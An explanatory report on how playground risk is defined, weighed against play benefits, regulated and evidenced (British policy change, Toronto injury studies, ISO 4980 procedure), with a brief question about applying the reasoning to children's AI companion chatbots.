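# Acceptable risk in children's play and in AI systems: does the playground argument carry over?

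## What do "risk", "hazard" and "acceptable risk" mean?

An acceptable risk is one that a particular person or body has judged worth bearing, for stated reasons. Engineers and product regulators use the idea routinely, but people have argued a great deal about applying it to children's playgrounds. For decades, the people responsible for playgrounds tried to remove the dangers. Around 2000, regulators and standards bodies began to weigh those dangers against what children gain from facing them. Children now also spend time with AI systems, and it is not clear that the same reasoning applies to harms that are psychological, slow and hard to see.

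Suppose a public park has a soundly built climbing frame, two metres high, and about once a year a child falls off it and breaks an arm. What would justify leaving it up?

Beaulieu and Beno (2024), in *Healthy childhood development through outdoor risky play*, a position statement for the Canadian Paediatric Society, report how often such falls appear in the records of Canada's hospital injury-reporting programme. Falls from playground equipment made up 4,090 of every 100,000 records, close to the figure for soccer (4,296) and about twenty times the figure for climbing trees (195). Deaths are very rare, with two related to playgrounds in Canada between 2007 and 2017. The hospital figures are shares of recorded injuries, so they don't measure how dangerous a single climb is, because far more children may use climbing frames than climb trees.

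### Harm, hazard and risk

The usual vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), which is written for people who draft standards. ISO and IEC are the international bodies for general and electrical standards, respectively. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Only harm to people matters for the climbing frame. "Health" is broad enough to include psychological harm, and a note to the guide extends its scope to long-term health consequences.

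A hazard is a potential source of harm. The height of a climbing frame is a hazard, and so are a loose bolt, a gap that could trap a child's head and the hard ground underneath. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

ISO/IEC break the probability of harm down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the climbing frame, these are how many children climb it and how often, how often one of them slips, and whether a child who slips can grab a bar or land on sand. The chance of grabbing a bar matters a lot in play because children can improve it with practice, without any change to the frame.

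The estimate also has to cover what children really do, including what ISO/IEC call "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Norwegian preschool children interviewed for Sandseter's *Categorising risky play* (2007) said the most frightening thing was to climb onto the roof of the climbing tower and jump off. The adults had forbidden this, but the children thought it was more fun than jumping from the places the manufacturer had intended.

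ISO/IEC leave open how to combine probability and severity. A common method is to multiply them for each kind of injury and add up the results:

Expected harm = Σ (probability of an injury × severity of that injury)

Suppose that severity means days of ordinary activity lost. With invented figures, one climb in 10,000 ends in a broken arm (40 days) and one in 100 ends in a bruise (1 day):

- Broken arm: 0.0001 × 40 = 0.004 days per climb
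- Bruise: 0.01 × 1 = 0.010 days per climb

The total is 0.014 days per climb, or 140 days a year if children climb the frame 10,000 times a year. Most of that comes from bruises. A frame that never broke an arm but bruised slightly more often would have the same total, but few parents would regard the two frames as equal. This is a good reason to follow ISO/IEC's advice to state what is acceptable for both probability and severity. It also matters whether an injury heals. In its lexicon of risk terms, OPSS, the UK's product safety regulator, cites European guidelines that grade severity partly by whether the victim can recover.

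ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on "the current values of society", and treat "acceptable risk" as a synonym. They define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a climbing frame can be safe even if a child could break an arm on it. ISO/IEC recognize that the public understands "safe" differently, and they advise drafters to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering".

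The definition does not specify who decides that a risk is acceptable. In practice, a parks department, a school or a parent standing underneath inspects a climbing frame, rather than society as a whole. Unless that person or body is named and gives reasons, nobody can check or challenge the judgement.

### The other meaning of "hazard"

People who write about play use the same words differently. For Beaulieu and Beno, a risk is a situation in which a child can recognise a challenge, assess it and decide what to do, for example how high to climb. A hazard is a danger that the child cannot recognise or cannot manage, such as a badly anchored slide that could topple. *Risk, Hazard, and Play*, a 2019 briefing from the Canadian Public Health Association, gives the example of a tree. The tree's height is a risk, which the child manages by choosing where to stop, while a rotten branch is a hazard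 that adults should find and remove. Ramsden, Jerebine and colleagues (2026) still insist on this distinction in the opening paragraph of *Outdoor risky play and health-related outcomes in children aged 3–12 years*, a review of 74 studies.

So the height of the climbing frame is a hazard in the standards sense, but not in the play sense if the child can judge it. A hidden loose bolt is a hazard in both senses.

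The meaning of "risk" also varies. In standards it is a quantity to estimate and usually to reduce, while in writing on play it is a kind of situation, often a welcome one. Brussoni, Gibbons and colleagues (2015) point out in *What is the Relationship between Risky Outdoor Play and Health in Children?* that the word once meant the probability of an outcome but has become a near-synonym for danger in everyday speech.

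When writers use "hazard" in different senses, they can appear to disagree when they don't. Beaulieu and Beno want adults to begin by eliminating hazards. Ball, Gill and Spiegal (2008), in *Managing Risk in Play Provision*, a British guide for playground managers, want children to experience "real, not make-believe, hazards", a line that now appears at the top of the South Australian Department for Education's *Outdoor learning areas*. But Ball and colleagues presumably mean things like height, and neither side is defending the rotten branch. Eliminating hazards in the standards sense would mean pulling down every climbing frame. Sandseter used that sense in 2007, writing that risky play includes exposing oneself to hazard. Under the later play definition, that would make risky play something adults ought to prevent.

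The play sense also has a weakness, because it sorts dangers by whether the child can perceive and handle them, which is a poor guide to their size. A child may see that a frame is high, decide to climb it anyway, and break an arm. The sorting also changes with the child, since a wobbly plank that a ten-year-old tests with one foot is a hidden danger to a toddler. Beaulieu and Beno admit that fire and play fighting do not fit neatly into either category. The distinction helps in deciding which dangers an adult should deal with and which a child can, but not in deciding how much danger to leave in.

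### Three rules for the climbing frame

One rule is to eliminate the hazard, as the standards define it, and to reduce it only where elimination is impossible. Sandseter, Little and colleagues, in *Risk and safety in outdoor play*, trace this approach to the workplace. For the climbing frame, this means taking it down or lowering it until a fall is very unlikely to break a bone. If neither is possible, the owner adds guard rails and softer ground.

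This makes sense. ISO/IEC aim for tolerable risk rather than zero risk, but they still rank design changes above guards, and guards above warnings, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. That rule is enough for the loose bolt. It is harder to apply to height, which is both a hazard and the reason children come.

A more permissive rule is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the owner keeps reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost far more than its benefit is worth. If rubber surfacing would prevent half the broken arms for the price of a few park benches, the owner should lay it. The owner need not then add a padded enclosure that would prevent one more break in ten years and cost as much as a new playground. According to *Benefit–Risk Assessment in Sport and Recreation* (Eager, 2024), Australia's standards body included the concept in a risk-management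 handbook in 1999.

A harder case is cutting the frame down to one metre, which costs very little and might prevent more fractures than the rubber. The evidence is mixed. Beaulieu and Beno cite a systematic review that found higher odds of fracture in falls from above 1.5 metres, and a New Zealand study that found no link with height. Whether ALARP requires the owner to lower the frame depends on what counts as a cost. If only money and effort count, and lowering the frame does prevent fractures, then ALARP requires it. If the lost climbing counts too, the owner is already weighing benefits and needs a way to do so.

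Risk-benefit assessment weighs the benefits of an activity and its risks in a single judgement. ISO's *Sports and other recreational facilities and equipment* (2023), the final draft of ISO 4980, calls this "benefit-risk assessment". It keeps Guide 51's definitions of harm and hazard but, unlike workplace safety, treats preventing injury as one goal among several and accepts that exposure to risk can itself be a benefit. Under this rule, the two-metre frame can stay up if the benefit children get from climbing it outweighs the broken arm. The owner may also reject a cheap way to reduce the risk, such as the saw, because it would take away too much of that benefit. *Children's play and leisure*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, similarly advises providers to keep controls proportionate and not to needlessly reduce the benefits of play or children's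 exposure to some risk and challenge.

Weighing risks against benefits does not make every risk acceptable. Ball and colleagues pair the aim of offering challenge with a duty to keep children from "unacceptable risk of harm". The European playground standard, EN 1176, sets similar priorities. In the passage that Eager quotes, the aim is first to prevent disabling or fatal accidents, and only then to reduce the severity of the mishaps that will inevitably happen as children extend their abilities. A climbing frame that regularly caused broken necks would be unacceptable however much children loved it. So would a frame with a gap that could trap a child's head, since the gap adds nothing to the climbing.

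Benefits are harder to weigh than harms. Sandseter and colleagues, who favour weighing the two, concede that injuries and their medical costs are easy to count while the benefits are intangible. ISO, drawing on the ethics of medical research, adds that risks and benefits often have no common scale and may fall on different people. An owner who weighs a fracture against a child's growing confidence is therefore making a judgement, and the expected-harm formula covers only the fracture.

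### Risky play

Most of the benefits that supporters cite are attributed to risky play, which is thrilling, exciting play that involves uncertainty and a chance of physical injury. Sandseter wrote this definition and developed the original six categories of risky play from the 2007 study, which followed 38 children aged three to five in two Norwegian preschools and included interviews with eight of the children and seven staff. Kleppe, Melhuish and Sandseter, in *Identifying and characterizing risky play in the age one-to-three years*, later observed 53 younger children in five Norwegian day-care centres and added two categories. The researchers saw all the examples below.

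| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Great heights | Boys of four and five climb a cliff above a beach |
| High speed | Children race bicycles, some with two or three riders, and two bicycles crash |
| Dangerous tools | Children whittle branches with knives around a fire pit |
| Dangerous elements | Children play along the edge of a drop of two to three metres |
| Rough-and-tumble | Children wrestle after a member of staff shows them a judo throw |
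| Disappearing or getting lost | Two boys crawl off into dense bushes and announce that they will be back at twelve |
| Impact (added later) | Toddlers throw themselves at a mattress or ride a tricycle into a fence |
| Vicarious play (added later) | Two-year-olds sit down beside a ski jump to watch |

Sandseter based the classification on only two preschools in one country and warned against generalising from them, but researchers in many countries have adopted the categories. In the interviews, staff and children disagreed about what was risky. Staff thought that knives and saws were risky, while some of the children found them merely exciting. Staff saw no particular risk in letting children wander into the woods, but the children found doing so frightening and very attractive.

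The later additions do not fit the definition well. A child watching somebody else go over a ski jump does not risk being injured by the jump. One-year-olds also often played in ways that carried hardly any danger of injury, such as on an upturned bowl ten centimetres high. Kleppe and colleagues therefore used a looser idea of risk-taking, in which a child chooses an option that could have negative consequences of some kind.

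AI systems are among the cases where the possible consequence is something other than a fall. A companion chatbot, meaning an AI system built or used for friendship, romance or emotional support, might help a lonely twelve-year-old practise talking to people, or might make the child less inclined to try. Either effect could take months to appear. ISO expects whoever assesses a risk to be able to "quantify or define the harm". A parks department can do that because it has an injured child, a date and a hospital record. A chatbot's possible harms leave no comparable injury to count, and it is an open question whether any of the three rules can work without that evidence.

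## Why did playground safety turn from removing hazards to weighing risks against benefits?

The change began in Britain around 2000. Injury counts there had stayed level through a decade of spending on softer surfaces and new equipment, deaths were already very rare, and people who worked in children's play complained that the safer playgrounds bored children. Britain's safety regulator accepted the case for weighing risks against benefits, and European, Australian and international standards followed. American regulators have changed their approach much less. Studies in Toronto suggest that some of the safety measures the reformers doubted do prevent injuries.

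### Making playgrounds safe

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) published its first playground handbook in 1981, which dealt mainly with falls. According to CPSC's *Public Playground Safety Handbook* (2015), every edition has advised against putting playgrounds over concrete, asphalt or paving, because falls onto hard ground can cause serious head injuries. ASTM International later published voluntary standards for impact-absorbing surfaces in 1991 and for public playground equipment (F1487) in 1993.

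In Britain, the pressure to make playgrounds safer came from consumer groups and the media, after some widely reported accidents. Gill (2018), in *Playing it Safe?*, describes a 1989 campaign by the BBC programme *That's Life*, which suggested that any playground injury, however slight, was a failure by the people running the playground. In the studio, the programme's team dropped china plates onto the bare floor and then onto rubber tiles. Gill objects that the demonstration treats children as fragile and unable to learn from mistakes.

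Europe-wide standards, chiefly EN 1176, later replaced Britain's own. They cover things like the height of equipment, the clear space around it and the surface underneath. Norway's government issued a regulation on the safety of playground equipment in 1996, and owners removed equipment in the years that followed. Toronto's school board removed the equipment at 136 elementary schools in the summer of 2000, after Canada revised its standards.

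Standards appealed to owners because an inspector could measure a gap or a drop and give a clear answer. Most countries do not legally require compliance, but Gill argues that owners came to treat it as the whole of playground safety. A risk counted as acceptable if the equipment met the standard.

### The British injury record

By the mid-1990s some insiders thought the removal of hazards had gone too far. Peter Heseltine, a playground inspector with the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, wrote in 1995 that "we have made playgrounds so monumentally boring" that children would go somewhere more interesting and usually more dangerous. The Danish designer Helle Nebelong complained about ladders with perfectly even rungs. Children climbing them never have to think about where to put their feet, so they learn nothing that helps on a tree or a rocky slope.

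HSE, the British safety regulator, paid for a study of playground injuries. The resulting report, *Playgrounds* (Ball, 2002), used a national database of visits to a sample of hospital emergency departments. About 180,000 people a year appeared to go to hospital after accidents in school and public playgrounds. Ball went through more than 4,000 individual records and found that many of these accidents had little to do with playground equipment. Children had tripped, collided, been hurt playing football or been stung by wasps. Ball estimated that fixed play equipment accounted for about 41,700 visits in 1998. Roughly 9% of visits led to a hospital stay, usually of a day or two.

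The number of relevant deaths also turned out to be smaller than it first appeared. HSE had recorded 14 deaths on playgrounds over 13 years, but these included children hit by vehicles and children who fell from school roofs. Only three or four involved the kind of play Ball was studying, or about one every three or four years. For comparison, Gill notes that traffic killed around 1,300 child pedestrians in Britain between 1989 and 1999.

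Reformers quote the injury trend more often than any other figure. Gill's 2018 summary gives 50,000 to 60,000 hospital visits a year for injuries from playground equipment, steady from 1988 to 2002 despite heavy spending on surfaces and replacement equipment. (The main text gives 50,000 to 70,000. Ball's estimate is lower because it leaves out most rope swings, indoor play, adventure play and anyone over 16.) The government scrapped the database in 2003, so the figure can't show what has happened since.

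It is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody recorded how many children used playgrounds, or for how long. If more children were playing, the new surfaces could have prevented thousands of injuries without changing the total. Ball suspected that use had fallen, in which case the risk to each child who still played may have risen. The total also combines opposite trends for different equipment. In Ball's tables, visits involving swings (including rope swings) fell from about 24,300 in 1988 to 17,200 in 1998, while those involving climbing frames rose from 13,800 to 18,300. Ball warns that such numbers partly reflect how common each kind of equipment is.

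Reformers had two explanations for why safety spending might achieve so little. One is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel better protected. Gill cites studies of taxi drivers who drove faster and braked later once they had anti-lock brakes. Children on rubber surfacing might likewise climb less carefully, and parents might watch them less closely. This is plausible, but Gill offers no measurements of it on playgrounds, and even if it does happen there, it might not cancel the whole benefit of a softer surface.

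The other explanation, from Heseltine, is that bored children leave playgrounds to find thrills elsewhere. Gill concedes that this would be difficult to show. The steady hospital count does little to support it, since playground injuries should fall if children leave, unless those who stay are hurt more often. To confirm it, researchers would need to find a matching rise in injuries from rivers, roofs and building sites.

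Ball had a better argument, which didn't depend on the trend. Driving carries a risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is high by most standards, but people accept it because they want to get around. Anyone who assessed only the danger would overlook this benefit and could recommend precautions that defeated the purpose of driving. Ball thought the same was true of playgrounds, and concluded that the right balance between play and safety "is a social and not a scientific matter".

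### From a British statement to international standards

In 2002 the Play Safety Forum, an advisory body that the British government had set up in 1993, published its position statement, *Managing Risk in Play Provision*. It stated that children need and want to take risks when they play, and that providers should protect them from "unacceptable risks of death or serious injury". That was a much narrower aim than preventing every injury. The statement carried weight because the forum's members included HSE, the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, the Child Accident Prevention Trust and representatives of the insurers.

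The people involved knew each other well. At the time, Gill ran the Children's Play Council, which hosted the forum, and Ball thanked all the forum's members for their help with the 2002 report. Both later wrote the 2008 implementation guide with Bernard Spiegal. They may still be right, but the British documents that followed rest largely on the same reading of the same injury figures, so they do not independently confirm one another.

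Government spending then created a practical need for a new method. In 2007 the government launched a £235 million play strategy for England, which required each top-tier council to build or improve at least 28 playgrounds. Its guidance favoured natural designs with features such as logs and boulders. Existing standards covered manufactured equipment fixed in the ground, so they were little help to a council that wanted to use a fallen tree. The 2008 guide gave councils risk-benefit assessment, which treats compliance with a standard as one consideration among several. For example, the developer of London's King's Cross used a written assessment to justify a swing inside a giant metal birdcage whose bars stood where the standard required clear space.

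The European standard changed in the same year, partly because of British delegates on its committees. The introduction to the 2008 version of EN 1176 accepted that learning to cope with risk may lead to "bumps and bruises and even occasionally a broken limb". The new version also loosened some requirements. Owners could now use grass under higher equipment, up to 1 metre or, in some countries, 1.5 metres.

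HSE issued a joint statement with the forum in 2012, after a government review of health and safety had endorsed risk-benefit assessment. The statement mattered because HSE can prosecute. HSE told providers that they did not have to eliminate or continually reduce every risk, and accepted that "the possibility of even serious or life-threatening injuries cannot be eliminated". It said a provider who took sensible and proportionate steps was highly unlikely to have broken the law. This tolerance did not cover dangers that add nothing to play, such as those from poor maintenance. HSE still endorses the statement on its website, in a version updated in June 2026.

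Australia first allowed playground operators to consider benefits as well as risks, and later required it. According to Eager's summary, the country's 2017 playground standard, AS 4685.0, requires operators who assess a playground to consider its purpose, its likely users and the need for "benefit assessment procedures instead of standard risk removal". Operators must do this to comply with the standard, but Australia has no legislation specific to playgrounds.

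In 2023, ISO 4980 extended the approach to sport and recreation in general. Eager, who supports it, traces its origins to a 1995 Australian and New Zealand standard under which risk managers were to balance costs, benefits and opportunities. Standards still set some numerical limits as well. The European playground standard, for example, caps the speed of a zip line at 7 metres a second and the height of a fall from it at 3 metres.

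The United States has taken smaller steps. The 2021 edition of ASTM F1487 added an appendix on identifying hazards and assessing risks and benefits. Enright (2021), writing for ASTM, says the appendix offers guidance and three examples of the process. Hunt (2025) reports that by late 2025 the F1487 subcommittee had 17 proposed changes under way, many of them about the risks and developmental benefits of equipment.

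One proposal would make it harder for children to climb the outside of enclosed towers and tube slides. Some of these towers are now 30 feet (about 9 metres) tall, so a fall could easily be fatal. Tom Norquist, a committee member and an executive at the playground company PlayCore, told Hunt that the standard was meant to prevent "life-debilitating injuries" rather than broken fingers, and to remove dangers that a child may not see or expect. Writers on play call this kind of danger a "hazard".

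CPSC has long accepted that playgrounds should be challenging. Its 2010 handbook recommended "graduated challenges" that children can perceive and choose to take on. But the latest edition, the *Public Playground Safety Handbook* (2025), has no chapter or headed section on weighing benefits against risks. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency describes the revision as focused on improving safety. Where the handbook conflicts with ASTM's standards, CPSC says its own advice gives more protection, and it tries to resolve the differences only if doing so would not reduce safety. The handbook is still guidance, although some states and insurers may require compliance with it.

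### Lawsuits and manufacturers

Many playground owners removed equipment because they feared being sued. The few available figures suggest that they overestimated this risk. New York City's parks department paid about $20 million for 577 playground claims over nine years, or roughly $35,000 a claim. Gill estimates that this was 0.4% of the city's liability payments, in a country where lawsuits cost far more, relative to the economy, than in most of Europe. In Manchester, council staff told Gill that payouts for playground accidents were almost unheard of.

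Even when payouts are low, the fear can be rational for the person in charge. A parks manager who leaves up a climbing frame may have to answer for a broken arm, but nobody sues over one that has been removed. Gill describes organisations responding by concentrating on proving that they followed procedures, at the expense of dealing with the dangers themselves. Complying with a standard is a convenient way to do this, though in Britain it is not a complete defence in court.

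Changes in the law helped the reformers. A 2006 act in England and Wales made explicit that courts can consider the side effects of a precaution. In 2015 the Supreme Court of British Columbia rejected a claim on behalf of a child who had fallen from equipment during a chasing game at a holiday programme, and discussed the benefits of managed exposure to risk in its judgment. A written risk-benefit assessment suits this reasoning because it records why the playground's owner kept a hazard.

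Manufacturers have influenced playground standards by sitting on the committees that set them. Gill reports that these committees are heavily weighted towards equipment makers and safety businesses such as inspection companies, which bring expertise but also have products and services to sell. When surfacing standards were introduced, playgrounds became more expensive and money moved from equipment to surfaces. Some rules had little evidence to support them. For example, EN 1176 in effect requires regular, level steps between parts of a climbing structure, on the assumption that uneven steps cause more accidents, but Gill found no study cited in the standard for this assumption.

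Companies don't always benefit from stricter rules, though. They can profit from rubber surfacing and also from taller, faster slides. During the latest revision of the CPSC handbook, the manufacturers' association IPEMA objected to the injury figures, arguing that including home playgrounds made public ones look more dangerous than they are. CPSC kept its estimate of more than 190,000 emergency-room visits a year for 2021 to 2023, because home and public playgrounds share the same hazards and the data do not separate them. The ASTM subcommittee has more than 250 members, including academics and government agencies, but its chair, Ken Kutska, told Hunt that it needs more people who represent the users.

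### Do the safety measures work?

The strongest evidence against the reformers' interpretation comes from the Toronto schools. In spring 2000, a consultant inspected the play equipment at all 398 of the school board's elementary schools. At 136 schools, the equipment posed a severe hazard, usually a possible fall of more than 1.5 metres or an unsuitable surface, and could not practically be repaired. By the end of 2001, 86 of these schools had new equipment that met the standard. Researchers compared injury reports from before and after the replacement at these 86 schools with reports from 225 schools whose equipment had not needed replacing.

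| Injuries per 1,000 pupils per month | 1999–2000 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| All playground injuries, replaced equipment | 2.61 | 1.68 |
| All playground injuries, comparison schools | 1.44 | 1.81 |
| Equipment injuries, replaced equipment | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Equipment injuries, comparison schools | 0.25 | 0.32 |

The researchers calculated that the new playgrounds had prevented 550 injuries. This assumes that injuries at the 86 schools would otherwise have risen at the same rate as those at the comparison schools. If they would have stayed level instead, the new playgrounds prevented about 320 injuries, which is still a substantial reduction.

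It is less clear that the new equipment caused the drop in injuries. Only about a seventh of the drop came from injuries whose reports mentioned equipment, and that part alone was small enough to be due to chance. Workers also fixed broken asphalt, icy patches and steep banks while replacing the equipment, so some of the benefit may have come from ordinary maintenance, which reformers do not oppose.

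A larger follow-up strengthens the case for the upgraded equipment. In *Safety standards and socioeconomic disparities in school playground injuries*, Macpherson, Jones and colleagues examined 374 Toronto schools in 1998–1999 and again in 2004–2007. Equipment injuries fell by 28%, from 0.50 to 0.36 per 1,000 pupils per month, while other outdoor injuries fell by only 7%. Before the upgrade, children at poorer schools were more likely to be hurt on equipment, but afterwards the difference was no longer statistically significant.

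Macpherson and colleagues had no separate comparison group and did not measure how much children played. Injuries would also fall if the new equipment was dull and children used it less. However, the study found no sign that children were getting hurt elsewhere in the schoolyard instead.

Researchers in Toronto also randomly assigned 37 schools due for new playgrounds to surfaces of either granite sand or wood fibre, and recorded injuries for two and a half years. Among the 19 schools that installed their assigned surface, falls from equipment broke 1.9 arms per 100,000 pupil-months on sand and 9.4 on wood fibre. Broken arms from other causes were about equally common in both groups, so the gap was probably not just a difference in how schools reported injuries.

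Those rates are based on few injuries, and not every school followed its random assignment. Across the 28 schools that stayed in the study, 20 children broke an arm falling onto wood fibre and two falling onto sand. Of the 14 schools in that group that were assigned to sand, seven installed wood fibre instead, because of worries such as sand getting tracked indoors or soiled by cats. The main comparison leaves out every school that switched, so it loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives. Even so, grouping all 28 schools by the surface they actually had gives a similar result, with 4.5 broken arms per 100,000 pupil-months on sand and 12.9 on wood fibre.

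The trial poses a problem for both sides. It suggests that the choice of surface can prevent many fractures, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that surfacing achieves nothing. But both surfaces had passed the standard test, in which an inspector drops an artificial head onto the ground, and wood fibre tends to do better than sand in such tests. The test concerns head injuries, and the trial recorded no serious ones on either surface. An owner who relied on the test alone could therefore have chosen wood fibre, on which children broke more arms.

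The British and Canadian findings conflict less than they seem to. Toronto replaced the worst third of its school equipment and compared the results with other schools. The British count combines good and bad playgrounds and has no comparison group, so the national total could easily hide a real improvement at the worst sites. Gill also accepts some of the evidence for safety measures, citing a 2018 review which found that better surfacing and lower equipment can reduce injuries, although the underlying studies were not of high quality. Neither set of findings shows whether children went to more dangerous places instead. Pupils can't leave the schoolyard at break, and nobody tracked where they went after school.

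The value of each measure is still in dispute. In the main comparison, a school of 400 pupils would have about one fewer broken arm every three years with sand than with wood fibre. Sand takes nothing away from the climbing, so a school that weighed risks against benefits would have good reason to choose it. Lowering the frame is a harder choice because none of the Toronto researchers measured what children would lose.

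## How is a playground's risk weighed against its benefit?

A small group writes down what children gain from a piece of equipment, how it could hurt them and what would reduce the danger. The group then decides, without a formula, whether to build, change or remove it. Published procedures cover who takes part, which dangers the group must deal with before any weighing starts, and what it records so that others can check the decision.

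### The ISO procedure

The final draft of ISO 4980 contains the most detailed procedure. The published version, ISO's *Benefit-risk assessment for sports and recreational facilities, activities and equipment* (2023), keeps the draft's introduction and definitions. ISO recommends a team of at least three people with relevant expertise, but no larger than the job needs. Members are usually designers, site managers and activity leaders, and they stay until the end of the first review cycle. The leader needs training and experience in bringing a committee to agreement. ISO does not list parents or children among the usual members.

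The team first establishes the context, which covers what it is assessing, where, under which laws and for what purpose. The purpose matters because, according to ISO, risks and benefits have meaning only in relation to an objective. For example, a steep bank is a nuisance beside a toddlers' sandpit but an asset on a BMX track. The context also includes any limits a regulator has already set, which the team must keep to even though ISO concedes that some may be arbitrary.

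Next, the team works out who will use the equipment and how, including foreseeable misuse. According to Eager, who represents Australia on the ISO working group, the team then lists the expected benefits, asks whether the location increases or reduces them, and looks for comparable places. It also identifies hazards and estimates how badly and how often they might injure someone.

To grade severity, ISO refers to the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which ranks injuries by their threat to life. A "debilitating" injury affects a person for more than a month, and a "life-threatening" one rates 4 or higher on the scale. The draft's definitions of injury all concern the body, so they would be little help to a team assessing psychological harm.

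The team then considers controls, such as a design change, a guard rail or supervision, and compares the remaining risk with the benefit. Eager explains that the activity goes ahead if the benefits outweigh the risks. If they don't, the team looks for further ways to reduce the risk and compares again. The comparison stage in ISO's draft also includes "benefit enhancement", so a team can make a doubtful proposal acceptable by increasing its benefit as well as reducing its risk. Eager accepts that some activities will remain too dangerous whatever the team does.

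Finally, the team records the benefits, the risks and the balance between them. It reviews the assessment at intervals, because an assessment of new equipment is mostly prediction. A distributor's summary of ISO (2023) describes the documentation as mandatory and mentions triggers for revising the assessment.

ISO distinguishes generic, site-specific and dynamic risk assessments, and illustrates them with skiing. A generic assessment covers a type of ski, a site-specific one covers a particular hill, and the skier and instructor make the dynamic one on the way down. For a climbing frame, the manufacturer makes the generic assessment before anyone knows where the frame will stand. The parks department then makes the site-specific one, which takes into account, for example, a nearby road or pond.

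A playworker makes dynamic assessments while the children play. Learning through Landscapes (LtL), a charity that promotes outdoor learning, gives an example in its *ropes risk benefit assesment 2024* (2024). LtL staff match rope play to a group's "competence (not confidence)", paying particular attention to fall height and swing speed. Ball and colleagues accept that staff cannot document such quick decisions in detail.

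Most public playgrounds have no staff. If the skier counts as an assessor, so does the child on an unstaffed playground, who is often the only assessor present. This demands a lot of the site-specific assessment, which should leave in place only dangers that a child can judge. The Play Safety Forum made a similar point in its 2002 statement, which Ball and colleagues reprint, that without supervision, managing risk depends mostly on the design of the space.

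### Dangers that nobody weighs

ISO says the benefits of exposure to risk should be balanced with excluding "unforeseen or unrecognizable sources of harm". This presumably means dangers the users won't foresee, since nobody can exclude a danger that nobody has foreseen. EN 1176 supports this reading, because its stated scope is to protect children from hazards they may be unable to foresee.

A gap that could trap a child's head is a clear case. The rules on head and neck entrapment in EN 1176 assume that small children will reach equipment meant for older ones, because supervision lapses or friends help them up. But the rules make no allowance for unusually large heads or helmets, so a child in a cycle helmet could get stuck in a gap that meets the standard.

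EN 1176 also caps the speed of cableways and limits falls from playground equipment to 3 metres. The 2008 version recommends an impact-absorbing surface under falls of more than 0.6 metres, though some countries, including Britain, accept grass for falls of up to 1.5 metres, subject to a risk assessment.

These numbers depend on the setting. Eager points out that the European standard for adventure parks limits neither the speed of a cableway nor the height of a fall from it, because riders wear a full-body harness and are usually supervised. The Cutsyke Play Forest in Castleford, northern England, has open platforms 4 metres above the ground. Nets around most of them limit possible falls to 3 metres, and barriers 1.3 metres high guard the places without nets. Ball and colleagues report that an independent inspector, who also checked for structural weakness and unexpected protrusions, found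 these measures sufficient.

Another form of protection can therefore replace a numerical limit. A hidden danger that adds nothing to play, which Ball and colleagues call a "bad risk", cannot be justified because it has no benefit to weigh against the possible harm.

Deciding whether to remove a hidden danger is harder when the danger has some benefit or removing it has a drawback. Mildly poisonous berries make a park more attractive, but a child may not recognise them as poisonous. In a hypothetical British example from Ball and colleagues, a council allows tree climbing and leaves some weak branches in place, partly because removing them might suggest that somebody had made the trees safe for heavy use. The Canadian Public Health Association would remove a rotten branch. Ball and colleagues call the branches "obviously weak", but that helps only if children can see the weakness too.

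Even the risk of death is not ruled out completely. The 2002 statement tolerates a very low risk of death or serious injury under these conditions:

- The likelihood is extremely low.
- Users can clearly see the hazard.
- The benefits are obvious.
- Reducing the risk further would remove the benefits.
- There is no reasonably practicable way to manage the risk.

The statement uses the example of a paddling pool, in which a child could drown even with a parent nearby. It gives no figure for "extremely low".

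Not every thrill justifies a risk of injury. Eager compares an amusement ride to a workplace, where the operator should remove hazards or reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A roller coaster rider gets the excitement but does nothing to control the danger, so a real chance of injury would add no benefit. On this view, a risk is worth keeping when facing it involves some skill or choice.

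### A written judgement or a score?

The British alternative to a numerical score is a form with boxes for benefits, risks, local factors, precedents, the decision, actions and monitoring. *Risk-Benefit Assessment Form* (Ball, Gill and Spiegal, 2014) asks the assessor to fill these in with ordinary sentences and reach "a single judgement". The suggested actions include increasing supervision and removing the equipment, but also adding features that increase risk and challenge. ISO devotes an annex to the Play Safety Forum's method.

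The published example is a swing on an oak tree in a fictional park. The assessor decides against an impact-absorbing surface because digging could damage the roots and matting could trip people, but requires removing a nearby stump and a slide that the swing might hit. Inspections follow after one month and after two months.

A reader can follow this reasoning and find its weak points. On Ball and colleagues' form, the assessor rates the danger of falls as low partly because children often make their own rope swings with little serious injury, but gives no injury figures. The assessor also describes a fall of more than 1.4 metres as very unlikely, although someone could calculate the fall height.

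A risk matrix is much quicker. Kidsafe NSW, an Australian child-safety organisation, gives a simple one:

| Likelihood | Major consequence | Moderate consequence | Minor consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Red | Red | Amber |
| Possible | Red | Amber | Green |
| Unlikely | Amber | Green | Green |

In the risk matrix, red means immediate action, amber means heightened action and green means business as usual. A manager with a hundred playgrounds could use these ratings to decide which to visit first. But the matrix rates both an unlikely broken neck and a likely graze as amber, and it does not account for benefits.

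The South Australian Department for Education combines the two methods. Its example form for tree climbing lists benefits such as confidence and problem solving, rates the risk with a matrix, and lists "non-negotiable elements", including bark chips 300 millimetres deep or impact mats under the branches. Listing the benefits helps staff consider them, but staff can still overlook them later. The department's accompanying guide allows an activity with a medium rating and tells staff to consider ways to reduce the risk further, but doesn't remind them to check what the children would lose.

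Ball and colleagues reject scoring for the overall judgement, arguing that benefits and risks differ too much in kind, that scores will vary with the scorer, and that scoring encourages people to rely on paperwork instead of thinking. Written judgements also vary with the writer, which weakens the second objection. Ball and colleagues themselves mention complaints that playground inspectors reach inconsistent findings.

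Without numbers, it is also harder to compare two sites or to find out later that the assessor was wrong. A good writer can also justify almost any decision. Children's Links, an English charity, told Ball and colleagues that its completed forms had helped it persuade head teachers and, on one occasion, the fire service. That is useful if the objectors are too cautious, but the same form could be used to persuade them to drop a valid objection.

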